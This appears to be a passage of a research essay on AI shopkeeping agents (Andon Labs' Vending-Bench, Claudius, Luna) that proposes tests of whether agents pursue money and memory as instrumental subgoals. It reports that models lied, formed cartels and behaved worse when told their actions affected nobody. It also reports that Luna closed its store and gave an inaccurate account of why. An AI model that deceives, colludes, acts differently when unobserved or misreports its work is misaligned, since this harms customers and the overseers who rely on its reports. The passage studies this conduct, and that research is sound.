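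Removing the profit goal would be the most useful of the three tests. The experimenters would have to delete both the sentence about profits and the line about bankruptcy, since the second also gives the agent a reason to protect its balance. They would then need to give it a goal with no direct connection to money, such as making the list of favourite drinks. If the set-up reading is right, the agent would lose interest in margins and talk less about building an empire. If the subgoal reading is right, it would still build up cash and might ask for more machines, because both would help it make a better list.

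Andon Labs has done something close to this in simulation. Petersson told Latent Space that models stopped lying and forming cartels when the company told them it would score them only on ethics, not on money. Prompts between the two extremes produced bad behaviour some of the time, and milder prompts produced less of it. Models behaved worse when the company told them they were in a simulation and their actions affected nobody. He gave no figures and wouldn't discuss Mythos, so these results concern other models.

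The results suggest that an agent's conduct depends heavily on its instructions, which fits the set-up reading. They don't refute the subgoal reading, because a goal of behaving ethically directly rules out cheating. An agent that wanted resources for some further purpose would still have to give up the cartel to get a good score. The drinks list has no such prohibition, so it would show whether the agent pursued money because it was useful.

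"Reminders" could mean two parts of the software, one of which is the reminder tool from the second phase. On the set-up reading, Claude would forget deliveries and leave requests unanswered without this tool. An agent with plans of its own would look for substitutes, perhaps asking a customer to write again on Friday, though a merely competent assistant might do the same.

The other is the simulation's automatic message to continue the mission. The bolder prediction from the subgoal reading is that an agent with a strong interest in continuing wouldn't need this message. The old Claude model that closed its business clearly did need it. Nobody has reported the same test on a model from 2026, but it would be easy to leave out the message and see how long the agent keeps working.

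### Whether agents start a memory of their own

Most experiments on agents' memory provide the agents with a memory system from the start, as the original Vending-Bench did. For Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs added what it calls proper note-taking and reminder systems. These experiments can show how agents use the records they are offered, but not whether they would create their own without being offered any.

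In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) leave more of the decisions to the agent. Their system, SOMEM, stores memory as ordinary linked documents, and the agent decides how to organise the contents. Software validates each update and produces views of the material by time, relationship and recency. To answer a question, the agent chooses what to search for and which documents to open, follows links, and can go back to the original evidence.

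Fu and colleagues conclude that agents can organise and use a lasting memory this way, and that extra reasoning effort can improve the answers further. One model can also use a memory that another model built. This suggests that notes in a shop like Claudius's, which changed models at least twice, can remain useful after the model that wrote them is replaced. But Claudius had to remember that there was something to look up, while agents in SOMEM have a memory system from the start and a question to answer that gives them a reason to open it.

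Andon Labs has also tried letting agents build their own tools. Backlund told Latent Space that in a setting similar to Vending-Bench, models were very bad at judging what they would need. When they could build a system for tracking inventory, he said, they designed complicated databases with features they had no use for, and didn't improve them as the business went on. The designs resembled what a customer might order from a programmer. We would expect this on the set-up reading, because models get a lot of practice writing software for other people.

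The clearest example of an agent starting its own records is Luna, which runs Andon Labs' San Francisco store. Luna had dedicated tools for scheduling staff, but according to Backlund, it lost track of them and began managing everything in text files it wrote itself, which became a mess. The store then stayed closed at weekends. Luna said this gave the team a break and let it concentrate on operations. When Luna checked the scheduling tools, it found that it had assigned people to work on those days.

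Backlund doesn't say whether Luna's instructions had encouraged it to keep files. If they hadn't, Luna chose to keep this record. Luna also relied on it, which left the store worse off. This looks more like confusion than an attempt to gain independence from Andon Labs, because the official tools still worked and Luna had stopped using them.

A controlled test could use the same general abilities that Luna had. The experimenters would give an agent a shop, a short context window and permission to write files, without mentioning memory in the prompt, and log every file it wrote or opened. To find out whether the contents mattered, they could then change one number in a file, such as a supplier's price from $24 to $26, and see whether the agent's next quote went up.
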